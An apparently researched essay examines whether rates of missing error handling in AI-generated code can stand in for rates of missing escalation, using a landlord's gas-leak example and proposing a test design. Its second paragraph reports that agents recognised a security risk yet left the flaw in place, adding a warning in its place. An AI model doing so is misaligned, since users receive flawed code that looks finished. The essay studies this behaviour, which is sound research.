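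These results are hard to apply to everyday use because the agents were instructed to ask about anything unclear, and the client was instructed to answer only what an agent asked. An ordinary coding assistant may ask fewer questions, and a real client might volunteer more information. The paper doesn't report separate results for requirements about urgency or notification. Its public dataset contains 512 individual requirements and their tests, so someone could count how many involve contacting a person and how often the agents missed those.

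Agents sometimes notice an unstated requirement without asking and still leave it out. Deng and colleagues traced 55.5% of the 1,186 flaws in their audit to security rules that the user hadn't mentioned, such as storing passwords safely. They then recreated the situations behind 70 of the flaws and had GPT-5.6 models redo the work. With a short request, the same flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Asking for code that was "ready for production" lowered this to 11.0%, but detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed them more literally. Across all the versions tested, the agent had explicitly recognised the risk in 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned. It often added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the code.

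These were all security flaws, and storing passwords safely is good practice in almost any program. But whether a report is urgent depends on the program's purpose, so the same rates can't be assumed to apply to escalation.

### Missed escalations by AI agents

Researchers have measured missed escalations when an AI agent decides whether to escalate, rather than writing code that will decide later. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models on 320 healthcare cases, 100 of which required escalation. With a controller that added explicit rules about the state of each case, the models still missed 12% to 24% of these cases. They also escalated 16 to 38 of the other 220, though escalation was acceptable in 6 to 10 of the cases they escalated.

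Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested agents on the broader skill of respecting constraints that a user hasn't stated, including those on privacy and catastrophic risk. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of 205 scenarios. These agents, too, were carrying out tasks, not writing software.

One of the false alarms in the healthcare test came from a text-matching rule, which a model might well write for the landlord too. The rule searched for "arm" followed by "numb", so it matched the phrase "pharmacy, lot number". The gas-leak function has the opposite fault and misses "I can smell gas in the hall". Counting escalation rules in generated code is therefore not enough, because a rule can be present and still pick out the wrong cases.

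## Can rates of missing error handling stand in for rates of missing escalation?

On the present evidence, rates of missing error handling can't stand in for rates of missing escalation. Researchers have many figures for missing error handling and none for missing escalation. The two omissions may well share a cause, but no published study appears to have measured both in the same programs, so nobody knows how closely they are correlated.

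### The case for a shared cause

A prompt usually describes what should happen when everything works, and the tests mostly check the same thing. If models leave out whatever nobody asks for or tests, they should often leave out both error handling and escalation.

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the part about prompts. They had 72 people use ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write a Python function that either suggested meeting times or checked whether a set of requests fitted the available resources. One group started prompting straight away. The second first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. The third filled in a longer template that also asked for rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour and edge cases.

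The programs failed an average of 21.5 of the 33 hidden tests in the first group, 19.7 in the second and 11.4 in the third. All three groups had the same task description, so people with the long template had to work out the extra rules themselves. A person could therefore infer much of what ChatGPT left out when asked to look for it. People in the first group also overestimated their pass rate by about 23 percentage points, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the gaps. The difference between the first and third groups is large, but it was not significant in an adjusted analysis that corrected for multiple comparisons.

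In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests in coding benchmarks. The attempts came from recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. An AI agent wrote new tests for requirements in each prompt and kept only those that the reference solution passed. A second agent rejected any test that demanded more than the prompt did. They found that 34.4% of the attempts failed at least one of the remaining tests. They point out that training a model to pass tests doesn't reward it for behaviour the tests don't check.

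The two omissions are also mechanically linked. Code can phone the control room about a failed page only if something detects the failure. A program with no error handling will therefore usually lack this kind of escalation too, unless an external monitoring tool alerts somebody when the program stops. This doesn't apply to recognising an urgent report, which happens before any call can fail.

### Why the rates could differ

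A shared cause would make the two omissions turn up together more often than chance, but it wouldn't make them equally common.

A programmer can see a missing try/except block in the code, but recognizing missing escalation requires knowing the rules of the field. The two rates also have different denominators, because almost every program that uses a network needs some error handling, while many programs never deal with anything urgent.

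Training data may also affect error handling and escalation differently. Public code contains try/except blocks in every kind of program, so a model can reproduce them without knowing much about the task. Code that follows a clinic's rules on dangerous test results is probably much rarer, and organisations often keep such code private. Models may therefore omit escalation more often than error handling. But ordinary writing is full of warnings about gas leaks, so a model might instead add an emergency rule to a repair desk's software and omit the timeout.

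Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models are better at guessing general conventions than rules for particular situations. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 on 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. When the prompt left a requirement out, the models still met it more than 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather. Escalation rules and retry rules such as "if the call fails, try again" are both conditional, and the models were writing text, not programs, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how much rates of missing error handling and missing escalation would differ.

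Onagh and Nayebi's data are only weak evidence that attention to errors goes with attention to other rules. Programs were 12 percentage points less likely to break a rule that must always hold when the participant's specification covered exception handling, and 35 points less likely when it listed such rules explicitly. Programs whose specifications covered exception handling were also slightly more likely to fail on edge cases. These are associations, and the templates made some specification items appear together, so the data can't isolate the effect of any one item.

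The construction-safety scripts come closest to a joint measurement. Uddin recorded whether each of the 450 scripts had error handling and whether it gave a clear safety directive, which isn't the same as escalation, but published only separate totals. There were 378 scripts without error handling and 142 without a directive. The number with both faults could be anywhere from 70 to 142:

| Scripts without a directive | If 70 have both faults | If 142 have both faults |
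|---|---|---|
| Among the 378 without error handling | 70 (18.5%) | 142 (37.6%) |
| Among the 72 with error handling | 72 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

The published totals could be true whether all or none of the scripts with error handling have a directive. A cross-table of the existing grades would show which is closer to the truth.

Even a strong correlation between missing error handling and missing escalation wouldn't tell us how often escalation is missing, because the studies of error handling used different standards and don't give a single rate to base an estimate on.

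### Four versions of the gas-leak function

The landlord's program can have error handling, escalation, both or neither. In this table, escalation means the function tries to alert a person to a gas leak.

| | No escalation | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| No error handling | Sends every report to the ordinary queue, and stops with an error if the queue's server is down | Pages the on-call staff about a leak, and stops with an error if the paging server is down |
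| Error handling | Sends every report to the ordinary queue, and catches and logs every error | Pages the on-call staff about a leak, and phones the control room if the page fails |

The original function belongs in the top right. The version in the bottom left could look like this:

```python
def handle_repair_request(request):
    try:
        reply = requests.post(QUEUE_URL, json={
            "description": request["description"],
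            "address": request["address"],
        }, timeout=5)
        reply.raise_for_status()
    except Exception:
        logging.exception("Could not queue repair request")
        return "failed"
    return "queued"
```

This function catches the error if the description is missing, or if the queue's server refuses the connection, never answers or reports a fault, so it would do well in a count of timeouts and exception handlers. But it doesn't alert anyone when a tenant reports a gas leak. The report joins the queue behind reports of dripping taps. If the queue's server is down, the report doesn't join the queue at all, and the only trace of the problem is in a log.

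A study that measured only error handling would rank this version higher than the original. But if the paging server fails once in every 1,000 calls, the original would alert an engineer to 999 out of 1,000 leaks reported in words it recognises, while this version would alert nobody.

A log entry does not replace an alert. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, a set of principles for keeping large online services running, reserves alerts for cases where a person must act immediately. In 76% of the 198 distributed-system failures that Yuan and colleagues examined, the software had produced an explicit failure message, yet users still ran into the problem.

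### When is the omission the model's fault?

A missing escalation rule may be the fault of the model or of the prompt, depending on what the prompt contained.

| The rule is | The prompt | If the program pages nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | "Page the on-call staff if a tenant smells gas." | The model ignored an instruction |
| Implied | Describes a landlord's repair desk, lists gas among the repairs and gives the paging service's address | A careful programmer would probably have added the rule or asked about it |
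| Unknown | "Save each incoming report to the queue." | The model had no way to know |

An omission is plainly the model's failure only when it breaks a stated rule, and recent models do make such omissions. Yao and colleagues audited a task that involved making a music server keep track of each album's image files. The requirements included a new database column for the file paths. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that used the column but never created it. The attempt passed because the benchmark's test checked only that the program could find an image file.

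Implied rules are harder to judge than stated ones. In an example from Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, a user asks an agent to turn on "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment but may still need calls from emergency contacts. They had two experts check that each requirement was discoverable and that ordinary users would share the expectation behind it.

Yao and colleagues treated an unstated requirement as implied, and counted its absence against the program, if at most half of the models skipped it. Otherwise, they blamed the prompt. This rule gave a sensible result on a task about alerts for failing websites. All seven attempts correctly announced that a site had recovered, but they gave a count of two successful checks where the reference solution gave zero. The prompt never said when to reset the count, so failing them would have been unfair.

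The same method would be a poor choice for escalation. If every model omitted the gas rule, the omission would count as a fault in the prompt, not in the models. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a requirement can be clear and still widely skipped. For a landlord's software, it would be better to ask people who run repair desks what a programmer should have inferred.

When a model breaks a rule it couldn't have known, the failure doesn't show whether the model was careful. *DevIntent* (2026) includes a task whose full version says to sort a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last numbers is odd, and in descending order if the sum is even. The shortened prompt asked only for a sorted copy. All five generated solutions broke the missing rule, as any programmer's probably would have. A model likewise couldn't guess a landlord's private arrangement to send lift faults to a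 particular contractor after 6 p.m.

This matters for the comparison because general practice calls for error handling, so the requirement is nearly always at least implied. If a study of escalation tested for rules the programmer didn't know, it would find a high omission rate even for a perfect programmer. The program would still fail the tenant, but whoever wrote the prompt would have to supply the rule.

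### A test that would answer the question

A good test would cover situations from many fields in which a program has to alert somebody, such as a gas leak in a rented home, a dangerous blood result at a clinic, or a pharmacy's vaccine fridge getting too warm. People from each field would confirm the alerting rule and decide how much context is needed to infer it.

Each task would have three prompts, with the rule stated, implied or absent. They could be written as in *DevIntent*, which started with a prompt that stated every constraint, removed some, and turned each removed constraint into a hidden test. All three escalation prompts should list the same ways to contact people, because a program can't phone a control room without its number. They should also contain about the same number of other requirements, since Yang and colleagues found that models followed instructions less reliably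 when prompts contained more of them.

The test software would then run each program against stand-in servers with a simulated clock. For the landlord's program, the runs could be:

| Report | Fault | The program passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Gas leak | None | A page reaches the on-call staff within five minutes |
| Gas leak | The paging server refuses the call, hangs or returns an error | A message reaches a person by another route within five minutes |
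| Dripping tap | None | The report joins the queue and nobody receives a page |
| Dripping tap | The queue's server fails for ten seconds | The report joins the queue after the server recovers |

The five-minute limit is only an example, and the experts would set one for each task. A log entry wouldn't count as reaching a person. The third run includes a dripping tap to catch programs that page somebody about everything.

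The last run measures error handling separately from escalation because a fault in the paging call cannot test a program that never makes the call. Comparing the first and last runs would put each program in one cell of the two-by-two table, and the counts would show how strongly missing error handling is associated with missing escalation. The second run would test the mechanical link by showing how often programs that handle errors also find another way to reach a person.

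Before testing any generated code, the researchers should write programs for all four cells by hand and confirm that the software classifies them correctly. Mahmud and colleagues did something similar with 58 reference solutions before each round of their crash tests.

Studies of how often escalation is missing should also include easy tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, which is useful for ranking models but would distort an estimate of that rate. The results would also need updating for new models. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones.

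### How many tasks would it need?

Suppose a model passes every time the prompt states the rule. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If each program fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n programs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

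(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 60 passes in 60 independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 3/60, or 5%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials with no failures. For gas leaks, even a 1% failure rate would be worrying.

The trials must be independent, and repeated samples of one task are not, because a model that misunderstands the task may do so in the same way every time. Suppose the 60 programs are ten attempts at each of six tasks, and all ten attempts at a task always succeed or fail together. The researchers then have six independent results, not 60. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for such a small number, but an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 39%.

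Using several models doesn't necessarily help. In one task that Yao and colleagues examined, the prompt was unclear about what a setting meant when automatic scrolling was off. All 30 attempts used the same interpretation, which differed from the reference solution's.

In the crash tests, Mahmud and colleagues found that 39% of 2,049 working programs were unsafe. Because solutions to the same task resemble each other, the researchers resampled whole tasks, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 49%. If the programs had been independent, the interval would have been about 37% to 41%. A sample of about 90 independent programs would give an interval as wide as the one the researchers found.

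For escalation, 60 different tasks with one program each would be much more informative than six tasks with ten programs each. Repeated attempts at the same task could still show whether a model is consistent on it, as long as the task is the unit of analysis.

Measuring the link between missing error handling and missing escalation would take more tasks. Suppose 30 programs have error handling, 30 don't, and about half of each group lack escalation. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 25 percentage points, so the researchers could detect only a very strong link. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 190 programs in each group, or nearly 400 tasks. If a newer model rarely omitted error handling, they would need even more tasks to find enough programs without it.
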